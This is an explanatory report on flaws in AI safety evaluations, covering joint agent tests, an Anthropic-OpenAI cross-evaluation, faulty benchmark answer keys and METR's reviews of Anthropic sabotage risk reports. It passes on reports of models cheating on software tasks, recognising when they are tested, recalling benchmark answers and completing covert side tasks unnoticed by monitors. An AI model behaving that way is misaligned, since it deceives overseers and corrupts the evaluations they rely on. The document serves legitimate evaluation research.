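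The network's next exercise tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. The network first published results in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. One part of the exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. An agent passed if it behaved safely, for example by refusing to obtain a fake passport or ignoring a malicious instruction hidden in a file.

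The larger of the two agents passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, with a mean of about 46%. The smaller one passed between 14% and 35%, with a mean of about 23%. These rates are well below those of the language exercise, but the comparison is loose because the models and tasks were different. A two-point difference in pass rate amounts to only about three tasks, and each result comes from a single run.

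The organisers used two AI judges this time. One disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports average disagreement rates of about 23% and 28%, and concludes that AI judges cannot yet reliably replace people in assessing what agents do.

A team relying on a test result can't tell from the disagreement rate alone how far off the final score is. Suppose people pass 46% of an agent's runs and a judge disagrees with them on 23% of the runs. If the judge is too lenient in every disagreement, its pass rate will be 69%, and if it is always too strict, 23%. If its errors cancel out, its pass rate will be 46% and it will seem perfectly accurate. In most languages the judges were too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than the human graders. A relying team should therefore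 ask for a sample that people have checked, with the direction of each disagreement.

Unreliable judges also make odd results hard to explain. South Korea's institute found that larger models generally passed more tasks than smaller ones, but in the fraud test one larger model did not. The institute could not determine whether that model was less safe or the judge had mislabelled its runs.

The human grades are also imperfect. Vij and colleagues report that graders sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again, and most languages had few graders. In the agent exercise, people disagreed over whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Some graders gave a pass or fail to cases that others marked as impossible to assess.

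The same answer can get a different grade under another country's law. Canada's institute translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright of a T. S. Eliot poem, but Eliot's copyright in Canada had expired in 2016. A grader applying the law of a country where the poem was still protected could reasonably reach the opposite verdict.

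The disagreement rates therefore mix errors with disputes over the rules. One judge wrote in its reasoning that an agent had started a harmful task, then wrongly labelled the run an "outright refusal". In other runs, an agent started a harmful task and stopped to ask for clarification. Human graders failed these runs because the written rules counted partial execution as a failure, while some judges passed them. Another team might reasonably have written a different rule.

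After feedback from the language exercise, the organisers of the agent exercise kept the judges' verdicts off the main grading sheet to avoid influencing the human graders. If graders in the language exercise saw the judge's verdict before deciding, the disagreement rates from that exercise are probably too low.

### Faults that every team inherits

After the pilot, the network began to agree on prompts before testing. It did this for the cyber tests in the language exercise, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that it made the review faster. But agreeing on methods in advance can also hide shared errors. If all three teams in the pilot had agreed to use the same faulty parser and token limit, they might all have scored about 90% and taken the matching results as confirmation.

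The cyber part of the agent exercise shows how a shared test can mislead everyone who uses it. The British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office ran two open models (E and F in the report) on two public sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and Intercode. They started from common settings, with ten attempts at each task, and then each institute varied different ones.

The reviewers searched the Intercode transcripts and found signs of faults in the test environment, such as missing files and timeouts, in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. In one task, the instructions referred to a file as "encrypt.txt", but it was actually named "encrypt.py". According to Seah and colleagues, this error directly caused four out of ten attempts to fail. Both models failed all ten attempts at another task, in which the agent could not download a required file that the reviewers could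 open in an ordinary browser.

Running these tasks again in the same environment would have produced the same failures. Reading the transcripts exposed the faults, and a person with no hacking expertise could have spotted the wrong file name. The reviewers got the 13% and 40% figures by searching for phrases such as "Timeout". An agent can meet a timeout and then fail for some other reason, so these figures are not necessarily the share of failures that the faults caused. Seah and colleagues also thought that more capable models could probably have solved these tasks by another route.

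In the hacking test, Cybench, Model E hit the limit of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts. But when the institutes doubled the limit, the model solved almost no additional tasks. Its transcripts show it repeating plans that had already failed. The limit was therefore defensible here, although it had been a mistake in the maths test. The institutes could only learn this by trying a higher limit, because the 81% figure alone could suggest that the model needed more tokens. UK AISI warns that the same limit might hold back a more capable model.

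The two public accounts of this exercise also contradict each other. Seah and colleagues found that Model E did worse at higher temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's output is), while Model F was hardly affected. UK AISI's shorter summary swaps the two models. The full account is more likely to be right, because it includes the results at each temperature and a plausible explanation, which is that Model F had other settings that limited its randomness. If so, an engineer who relied on the summary would be careful about the temperature of the wrong model.

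### When two companies tested each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried another kind of cross-check, in which each company ran its in-house safety tests on the other's public models and, for comparison, on its own. Both relaxed some external filters that would have interfered with the tests. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's results, and OpenAI (2025) published its own results on the same day in August.

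In the pilot, three teams ran the same test on the same model, so their scores should have matched, and any gap needed explaining. In the exchange, only one company ran each test, so comparing scores could not expose a parsing error in either company's code. The exchange could instead show whether a developer's opinion of its model holds up under tests the developer did not design. Agreement between the two companies is stronger evidence than agreement between two runs of the same test, because the companies are less likely to have made the same mistakes.

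Some of the teams' findings agreed. Bowman and colleagues found OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to be as well aligned as Anthropic's own models or better, and OpenAI wrote that its internal tests had also shown its reasoning models to be robust. Bowman and colleagues did see worrying behaviour from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially in helping with misuse.

But testing another company's model is hard. Anthropic ran most of its tests through a text-only tool set-up built for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of all transcripts, almost certainly because of that set-up. It also discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns. In a test of whether models could carry out sabotage without a monitor noticing, the Claude models succeeded far more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to these technical limits. A team that saw only the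 scores might have accepted a negative finding about OpenAI's models that was partly due to poor elicitation.

OpenAI had trouble grading its test, which used about 20 jailbreak variations of each of 60 forbidden questions. Its automated grader rated the Claude models slightly below o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the errors, OpenAI's staff concluded that the grader caused most of the gap. In one case, a landlord asked how to hide discrimination against tenants. Claude Opus 4 replied with a list of lawful criteria and a reminder to apply them equally to everyone, and the grader marked this as a failure. Such grading mistakes affected every model but were more common for the Claude models, so they distorted the comparison as well as the individual scores.

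Both companies had also designed many of the tests around the weaknesses of their own models. OpenAI's staff had found some of the hostile prompts by attacking particular OpenAI models, then tried the same prompts on Claude. A model that resists prompts written for a different model may have other weaknesses that nobody has looked for. Both companies declined to make precise comparisons for reasons like these.

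The government network picked a judge from a different model family to avoid bias, whereas Anthropic used its own Claude Opus 4 to score both companies' models. Anthropic hid the models' names from the judge, which helps, but a judge might still favour answers written in a style like its own.

The companies exchanged results before publication to reduce the chance of serious misunderstandings. Bowman and colleagues expect such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because they take a lot of organising and require experience with unfamiliar models. They think publishing test materials would reach more people. It would also let anyone repeat exactly the same test.

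### From public benchmarks to secret tests

Developers can't publish their most dangerous biology questions, and the institutes' exercises used mostly public tests on open models. The network conceded that GSM8K and SQuAD 2.0 were probably saturated, meaning models already scored too high for the tests to distinguish between them. It used them anyway to study the process.

The same kinds of error should occur in secret tests. A parser or a token limit works the same way whether the question is about arithmetic or viruses, and an agent that cannot open a file will fail at either. The agent exercise found such faults in hacking tasks, which are much closer to dangerous-capability tests than school maths is. Errors in a secret test may be more likely to go unnoticed, because usually only one team runs it. If Singapore had been the only team in the pilot, nobody would have had much reason to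 question its 89.9% result.

The size of an error in one test can't be used to predict its size in another. Prompting was associated with a gap of more than nine points on SQuAD 2.0, but changes to the prompt had no significant effect in the cyber tests, so we can't infer how much a better prompt would raise a score in virology. The pilot also involved only three teams and one model, so it shows that competent teams make such mistakes but not how often. The models are also old now, and newer agents can work for much longer, which gives token limits and broken tools more chances to affect the results.

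Grading will probably be harder in secret tests. The three institutes could agree on the right answer to a maths problem once they had read the transcript. Experts who read the same laboratory plan may still disagree about whether it would work, as Anthropic's chemists did, and reading the logs will not resolve the disagreement. Agents also sometimes wrote as though they knew they were in a simulation, and repeating a test does not help if the model treats every repeat as a test. Seah and colleagues counted at least two English cases of such writing for the larger agent and five for the smaller one.

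Secrecy also makes it harder to use the method that solved the GSM8K puzzle, since a biology team may not be free to send its transcripts to another institute. The team could still share the number of replies that reached the token limit, answers the parser could not read and tool calls that failed. In the pilot, those counts would probably have led the teams to Singapore's problem without anyone disclosing a question.

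## What subject experts find when they re-check tests

To find a wrong answer in a test's key, someone who knows the subject has to work through the question again. Counts of cut-off replies and failed tool calls can show that a team ran a test badly, but they can't reveal an error in the key, and neither can repeating the test with the same key. Several groups re-checked questions this way in 2025 and 2026, mostly in tests of general ability in physics, biology, mathematics and programming. Their results show how expert-written tests go wrong, but they don't measure how often tests of virology or hacking do.

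### Ninety-eight rejected answers in physics

Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of 2,500 very hard academic questions from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. Models have scored poorly on its physics questions, although some physicists have found the same models capable. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had specialists examine this exam and five other physics tests to look for an explanation.

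They took the 202 physics questions that a model can answer without seeing an image. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had up to five attempts at each and stopped once the grader accepted an answer. The grader rejected every attempt at 98 of the questions, and physics PhD students then examined those 98. For each one, a student saw the question, the reference answer, the model's answer and a preliminary review written by an AI model, and chose one of three causes:

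- Benchmark error: the question or the reference answer is defective. This includes ambiguous questions and questions that omit an assumption the reader cannot infer.
- Grader error: the question and the key are sound and the model is right, but the grader marked it wrong.
- Model error: the question and the key are sound and the model is wrong.

The reviewers attributed 86 of the 98 rejections to the benchmark, 4 to the grader and 8 to the model. In one question, the answer was a ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ. Such quantities are never negative, so their ratio can't be either, but the answer in the key was −√2. The key had an arithmetic error in the last step, and the model's answer, 2 − √2, was correct.

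The reviewers had to choose "benchmark error" whenever the question or answer key was defective, even if the model had also made a mistake, so the model may not have solved 86 more problems than its score suggested. An ambiguous question may also have no single right answer. The labels are judgements too. Two students reviewed 84 of the questions and chose different causes for 24 of them, and a third review settled those cases. Even if the third review had wrongly chosen the benchmark all 24 times, benchmark errors would still account for 62 of the 98 rejections.

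The same study has better evidence from CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions in condensed-matter theory. Specialists reviewed all 50, whether or not the model had failed them, and sketched their own approach to each before reading the reference solution. They found errors in 30 questions, repaired 29 and dropped one. After these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with the same grader. Only one specialist reviewed each question, though, so nobody knows how often a second would have disagreed.

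In two other sets, the reviewers attributed most of the rejections to errors in the marking software (40 of 56 on PHYBench and 48 of 74 on PRISM-Physics). One PHYBench question asked for the tension in a rope tied around three balls of weight P. The model answered P/(3√6) and the key was √6P/18. These expressions are equal, but the program awarded no marks. A security engineer could have caught that error using school algebra, without knowing any mechanics.

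### When experts disagree with the key

In 2025, FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, examined the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), FutureHouse used one of its agents and some independent experts to compare the official answers to 321 text-only questions with published research. Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* puts the share of incorrect or misleading answers at 29%.

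Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report in *Humanity's Last Exam* that the exam's own team ran two general audits of 200 questions each before its release. They estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the official answers overall. FutureHouse's analysis later prompted the team to review a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions separately, and experts disagreed with about 18% of those answers.

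FutureHouse counted answers that the literature contradicts, whereas Phan and colleagues counted answers that experts dispute, so both sets of figures may be right. A disputed answer isn't necessarily wrong. The question's writer may have spent years on a topic that the reviewer last studied as a student. Two specialists may interpret the question differently and each be right under their own interpretation. Or the field may be divided, in which case the mistake was writing a question with one official answer. Agreement among reviewers doesn't prove that an answer key is right either, because they may have learned the same error from the same textbook.

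The disagreement rate also depends on how the auditors count. If one dissenter is enough, the 18% in biology, chemistry and health becomes 25%. Some increase is inevitable even with good questions. Suppose that three reviewers each object mistakenly to 5% of sound questions, independently of one another. The share of sound questions with at least one objection is then

1 − 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 14%.

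A team that relies on a finding such as "experts disputed 14% of the answers" should ask how many experts reviewed each question and what happened after one of them objected.

Many faults in biology tests seem to be ambiguities. BixBench tests models on analysing biological data, and experts revised 17 of the 50 questions in its "verified" subset. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) divides those revisions into 24 separate issues, 21 of them in the instructions. One question asked for a correlation without making clear whether to use gene expression, fold change or P-values. A biologist could do the analysis correctly and still get a number that differs from the answer key.

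### Why the hardest questions are often faulty

Phan and colleagues kept a question only if the leading models of the time failed to answer it. This rule was meant to keep the exam hard, but models will also almost always be marked wrong on a question whose answer key is wrong. Reviewers did not have to verify an answer if doing so would take more than five minutes.

An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong answer keys. The models answer 80% of the 950 sound questions correctly and fail all 50 faulty ones. If the organisers keep only the questions the models failed, they keep 190 sound questions and 50 faulty ones, which raises the faulty share from 5% to 21%. If a better model then solves 90% of those 190, it still fails 19 sound questions and the 50 faulty ones, so faulty questions make up 72% of its failures.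 This may be much of the reason why the physics reviewers attributed so few rejections to GPT-5.6 Sol.

The same pattern appears in *BioEVAL* (Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues, 2026), a bioengineering test from 22 research groups. Ye and colleagues ran 21 models on its 380 multiple-choice questions, which had already passed expert review and a central quality check. They then mixed the 20 questions that the fewest models answered correctly with 20 that every model answered correctly. Specialists from 17 groups judged the 40 questions without knowing which were which. Based on these votes, Ye and colleagues marked 2 questions for removal and withheld 19 for revision. Of those 21, 16 came from the hardest 20 and 5 from the easiest 20. When nearly every model had failed a question, the reviewers often blamed ambiguous wording, unclear superlatives such as "least important", or more than one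 defensible answer.

An audit of 40 of BioEVAL's 380 questions found that 21 needed changes, but this doesn't establish how much of the whole test is faulty. A rate of about 6% (21 of 380) would assume that the 340 unaudited questions have no faults. The rate of 21 in 40 can't be applied to the whole test either, because half of the audited questions were the ones most likely to be faulty.

OpenAI's audits of two programming tests also began with suspicious items. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems taken from real repairs to open-source software. A model changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024, after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers re-examined each of 138 problems that the company's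 older model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found material faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests imported a function by the name "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so many valid fixes failed.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. OpenAI's staff, with AI agents doing most of the investigation, judged 200 of these broken. Five engineers also reviewed each task, forming their own view before seeing the automated analysis, and put the number at 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

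| Test | Questions | Which ones experts examined | Faulty | Minimum share of the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics in Humanity's Last Exam | 202 | 98 that the model always failed | 86 | 43% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | All 50 | 30 | 60% |
| BioEVAL (multiple choice) | 380 | 20 hardest and 20 easiest | 16 and 5 | 6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 138 that o3 often failed | 82 | 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 286 that a filter flagged | 200 or 249 | 27% or 34% |

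The last column is calculated as if every unexamined question were sound, which is too generous, and as if all the auditors' labels were correct, which may be too harsh. Only the CMT-Benchmark figure covers a whole test. OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro is broken also assumes that the filter missed few faulty tasks among the 445 it did not flag.

Selective sampling affects the corrected score as well. Ansari and colleagues dropped the 86 faulty questions from the physics part of the exam. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed all of them in the audit run, so dropping them would by itself raise its share of solved questions from 104 of 202 (51%) to 104 of 116 (90%). When the team ran the model again, it solved 91% of the remaining questions at least once in four attempts. That may be a fair estimate of its ability, since a faulty question measures very little, but nobody looked for faulty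 questions among the 104 it had passed, or for ones that only its competitors had failed. CMT-Benchmark doesn't have this problem, because the specialists reviewed every question and kept 49 of the 50. It is the cleanest evidence that faults in the questions and answer key alone can hide a large part of a model's ability.

### Which way the errors push a score

A wrong key usually makes a capable model look weaker. Let f be the share of faulty questions, k the share of sound questions that the model answers correctly, and m the share of faulty questions on which its answer happens to match the key. Its score is then

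score = (1 − f) × k + f × m.

Suppose that a quarter of the questions on a virology test are faulty, that the model answers 90% of the sound ones correctly, and that it matches a faulty key 10% of the time. Its score is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

If the developer treats 0.80 as a marker of notable capability, the biology team will report a negative finding about a model that answers nine in ten sound questions. Even a model that answered every sound question correctly would score only 0.775, so this test could never return a positive result. In the earlier example, where 10% of models were above the threshold, a negative finding from this test would leave the probability that a model is above it at 10%, whereas one from a good test lowered it to 2.4%.

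Comparing the model with people who sit the same test helps, because the faulty questions lower their scores too. If experts answer 80% of the sound questions correctly and match a faulty key as rarely as the model does, they score 0.625, and the model is correctly ranked above them. The comparison misleads if the experts share the beliefs of whoever wrote the key, because they will gain marks that the model loses. Anthropic's markers for Mythos 5.1 include a fixed score on the virology tasks and a comparison with people on the RNA task. A faulty key would probably distort the fixed score more than the comparison.

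Some faults raise scores instead. For 9.4% of SWE-bench Pro tasks, the most common issue named by the engineers who reviewed them was inadequate hidden tests, which let an incomplete fix pass. In the agent-assisted review, the figure was only 4.1%. OpenAI also found that models from three developers could recall original fixes or details of problem statements from SWE-bench Verified, so they had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff had considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model recalled in its written reasoning when the software had introduced that parameter.

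Both kinds of fault can affect the same score. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3%. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, the model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, whether through weak tests, memorization or a lucky guess about an unstated requirement. Simply adding a margin for bad questions can't correct such a score.

These programming audits bear directly on dangerous-capability evaluation. OpenAI tracks progress in autonomous software engineering under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that contains its capability thresholds, and acknowledges that flawed evaluations can misrepresent the case for a model's safety. A biology or misalignment team that reads "the model solved 60% of the coding tasks" cannot tell whether the other 40% were too hard or broken. If the finding is negative, the team should first ask whether the failed tasks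 were broken.

### Tests whose questions are secret

Outsiders could find the errors in Humanity's Last Exam because they could read its questions and answers, which they can't do for a secret biology test. FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, is a closer comparison because most of its problems are unpublished. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems. In May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, and Epoch expected most of the flags to be valid. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) announced an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Until then, people who used the scores relied mainly on the expert vetting.

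CritPt, a set of 70 research-level physics challenges, has public questions but a private answer key. Its evaluation service returns a total score without showing which answers it rejected. Ansari and colleagues could find specialists for only 56 of the challenges. The specialists worked out their own answers and found defects in 21 of the questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's official score on all 70 was 32.3%. Marked against the specialists' answers, it scored 82.6% on the 56 before any questions were repaired. The two scores cover different sets of questions, but Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the evaluation rather than to flaws in the questions. An outsider can't tell whether the error is in the private key or in how the official grader compares answers.

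The specialists may have made the same kinds of mistakes as the tested model, because they were allowed to use AI tools as long as they verified the results themselves. A separate audit by Anthropic somewhat reduces this concern. Anthropic obtained expert corrections to 31 CritPt questions, and its own Fable 5.1 then scored 88.4%, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's 87.5% on the specialists' repaired set, although the questions, graders and models differed.

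Expert authors and one round of review by their colleagues are not enough to show that a secret biology test's answer key is right, since most of the tests above had both. But nobody can assume that a secret test has the same error rate as those tests. A team that did not select questions for being hard for models would probably have fewer faulty ones, and a team that did might have many more.

Unlike algebra keys, biology answer keys can also go out of date. For *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026), reviewers compared an AI agent's answers with the BixBench key on 205 tasks. They traced disagreements to vague requirements, reference analyses that did not match the written question, changes in software or databases, defective data, and mistakes by the agent. In some cases the official analysis reproduced the stored answer without answering the question as written, so checking only that it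 ran and gave the expected number would have missed the problem.

Answer keys for cyber tests are easier to check. If a person can retrieve the hidden flag from the instructions alone, the task is solvable and the flag is right. The environment could still break later, or a shortcut could let a model get the flag without the skill being tested. This check also doesn't show whether a task marks partial progress correctly, since the marking script may accept only one route, as the SWE-bench tests did.

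Secrecy probably also changes the balance of errors in a test, and may tilt it further towards making a model look safe. Models are less likely to have seen secret questions in training, which reduces one source of inflated scores. But wrong answer keys remain, and fewer people can notice them.

A developer can reduce this problem without disclosing any questions. It can ask a biologist who did not write the test to answer a random sample of questions, including ones the model passed, before seeing the key. If 10% of the questions were faulty and the biologist recognised every fault, the chance of finding no faulty questions in a sample of 30 would be about 4%. In a sample of ten it would be about 35%, so a clean result on ten questions would give a team little reason to rely on the score.

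## What outside reviewers found in developers' risk reports

A developer can draw the wrong conclusion from a test even when its answer key is correct and its logs are clean. Dozens of findings may support one judgement in a risk report, so anyone checking that judgement has to ask whether the findings are true and whether they justify it.

METR published three reviews of this kind between October 2025 and May 2026, all of reports by Anthropic. The reviews are useful case studies of specialists checking another team's argument. But they cover only one developer, which agreed to be reviewed, so they can't show how common the weaknesses are. A developer that refuses outside review may well write worse reports.

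### How METR rates an argument

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, where sabotage means actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic described the pilot as practice for obligations it might later have under its safety policy (*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covers the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) is about whether Opus 4.6 could cause a catastrophe by automating research.

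In each review, METR picks out the main claims and gives each one separate ratings:

- Adequacy of information: does the developer explain the evidence clearly, or are there gaps it could easily fill by sharing more?
- Analytical rigour: does the reasoning support the claim, and is the developer's confidence in it about right?
- Agreement: does METR think there is strong evidence for the claim, in the report or anywhere else?

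Because the agreement rating can draw on outside evidence, METR can agree with a claim after finding the developer's argument for it poor.

METR also grades each disagreement as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue creates meaningful uncertainty about some claim but does not overturn the main conclusion. A critical issue probably affects the main conclusion. METR found no critical issues in any of the three reviews. The table shows how it rated each main conclusion after Anthropic had made or promised revisions.

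| Review | Anthropic's conclusion | Analytical rigour | Information | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk from Opus 4 is very low | Significant issues | Significant issues | Agree |
| March 2026 | Sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| May 2026 | Risk from Opus 4.6 automating research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |

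Someone who read only the last column would think that METR had accepted Anthropic's case three times.

### What METR learned by asking

For the March review, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and a draft of its own internal review, and METR asked for clarification on more than two dozen points. Some of the answers eased METR's concerns. For example, Anthropic had used an AI model to scan its training environments, the tasks on which it trains models by rewarding success, for anything that might reward seeking power. METR at first rated the lack of detail about this scan as a significant issue. Anthropic then shared more results and disclosed that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the environments, a gap that any engineer could have asked about. Its staff had given those environments a basic check by hand. METR then reduced the issue to minor.

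Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It told METR privately that these experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performs worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in the report's other experiments. METR's reasoning seems right to me for any team that relies on another team's findings, because an error that made a model look too dangerous is still evidence about how carefully the original team checks its work.

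In the pilot, METR asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" of assumptions METR needed to make, such as that Anthropic knew of no reason for the model's written reasoning to be misleading. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on that reasoning. Such pressure matters because monitors can learn less from a model's reasoning if the model was trained to make it look acceptable. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. It looks like whoever completed the checklist made an honest mistake by relying on an incomplete account of the training.

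METR tried to check the other answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but it had completed only one interview by the time it published. That interview revealed no substantial inconsistencies, though one interview is a limited check. METR also took a good deal on Anthropic's word, including estimates of how much more computation had gone into newer models, which it could not directly verify.

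Readers then have to take some of it on METR's word. In March, METR dropped a complaint about why Opus 4.6 had become more willing to help with AI safety research, because Anthropic had explained the cause privately. The public can't see the explanation that satisfied METR. This adds METR to Hardwig's chain of people who each rely on the next.

Anthropic also revised its reports. Before the pilot report came out, the number of issues fell from 17 minor and 6 significant to 9 minor and 3 significant, including some new ones. For Opus 4.6, METR sent its draft review on February 25, 2026, and Anthropic returned a revised report on March 3. METR then issued a second version of its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) for the revised text, removing two significant issues and six minor ones.

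Six days is hardly long enough to run new experiments, but Anthropic could address both of the significant issues that METR removed by rewriting its argument. The first was that Anthropic looked for the origins of misalignment mainly in reinforcement learning (training by reward), although earlier stages of training might also cause it. The second was that METR wanted a clearer account of which capabilities a model would need for sabotage. METR's doubts about the tests themselves remained, so the shorter list of issues is evidence that Anthropic's argument improved, not that its model became safer.

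METR (2026) recommends that people read its review of the original version. This is good advice for anyone deciding how far to rely on Anthropic's next report, because that review shows what Anthropic's own process had missed and is about the closest thing to a track record available to them.

### One assessment under three conclusions

In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic argued that sabotage risk was low on each of eight pathways, the routes by which a model might prepare the way for a catastrophe. METR fully agreed about five. It only "mostly" agreed about the other three, and found significant issues in the reasoning for each:

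- The model does slightly worse work across many safety research projects (pathway 1).
- The model poisons the data used to train future models (pathway 4).
- The model sabotages decisions inside major governments (pathway 8).

A safety laboratory, a data pipeline and a ministry have little in common, but METR had the same main objection to all three arguments. Each relied on Anthropic's alignment assessment, the set of tests and audits for harmful aims, and METR thought that the assessment was not sensitive enough to provide strong assurance. The model might recognise the tests, and METR knew of low-severity misbehaviour that the assessment had not caught. For example, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its software tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5. (It warned that it had used different infrastructure and different checks for the two models, so the comparison is rough.)

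The weakness also affected one of the report's four general claims, that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide harmful aims from the assessment. METR rated its agreement with this claim "uncertain", the lowest rating in the review. METR fully agreed with the report on some pathways, presumably because other evidence, such as limits on the model's access, gave those conclusions enough support.

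An invented number shows why shared support matters. Suppose that each of the three arguments has one other support besides the alignment assessment, and that each of these has an independent 10% chance of failing. As long as the assessment is sound, all three arguments hold. If it is unsound, the chance that at least one of them has nothing left to support it is

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 27%.

The eight pathways rely on a shared finding within a single document, so they do not provide eight separate reassurances. Two tests that share a supplier have a similar problem.

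Anyone writing an overall judgement could note next to each finding which conclusions depend on it. METR suggested something similar in 2025, when it asked Anthropic to say more clearly which evidence was critical to its conclusion. Anthropic does list the assumptions that must hold for its sabotage assessment to cover later models too. In 2026, METR noticed that the list was missing an assumption from the pilot, that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model on a large scale. Without that assumption, Anthropic's argument that Claude is unlikely to sabotage research at rival companies would be much weaker.

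### The survey of sixteen employees

Anthropic found it harder to establish what Opus 4.6 could not do. The model had saturated most of the automated tests of research ability, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that runs the model and connects it to tools). Anthropic wrote that none of the 16 believed it could.

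Five of them had first answered otherwise. Three had thought it likely and two already possible. METR wrote in March that all five changed their answers after Anthropic contacted them. METR considered Anthropic's wording a slight overstatement and worried that people might have felt pressure to change their minds.

When METR reviewed the research section of the broader risk report, Anthropic told it for the first time that one of the five respondents had never directly answered that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different". METR (2026) wrote in the summary of its original May review that Anthropic had miscounted a missing response as a negative one.

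| | Below threshold | Likely within three months | Already possible | No direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 11 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| After follow-up | 15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| As Anthropic reported them | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

METR's March statement that all five had changed their answers was therefore wrong too. Its specialists had recognised that the follow-up was a weak point, but they relied on Anthropic's description of it. If a third organisation had cited METR, it would have seemed to have outside confirmation of Anthropic's error.

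Anthropic said, plausibly, that the respondents who changed their answers had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of the conversations, but found no reason in them to suspect strong pressure. If Anthropic is right, though, nearly a third of the respondents either misread the most important question or quickly changed their minds about it, which is a reason to distrust the other eleven answers as well. Anthropic followed up only on the answers that implied higher risk, so it did not check whether any of the other eleven respondents had imagined too hard a threshold.

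The survey also lacked an answer for very low probabilities, though this was less important than its other faults. According to METR, the lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% would both have chosen it, so even 16 sincere answers of "Unlikely" could not establish that the risk was very low. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

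The survey's wording may also have influenced respondents. Its title named the safety level that Anthropic hoped to rule in or out, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. More fundamentally, METR was sceptical, after its own randomised trials with software developers, that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work, let alone what a model they have used only briefly might do with better scaffolding.

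METR treated the small sample as a minor issue. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random and all had clearly answered no, about 17% of its staff could still have disagreed without making that result very surprising:

0.83 × 0.83 × … (16 times) ≈ 5%.

A larger survey would narrow this range, but only by measuring employees' beliefs more precisely. If employees are all poor judges of the model, surveying 200 of them would not make the estimate more accurate.

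### Agreeing with a conclusion the evidence does not establish

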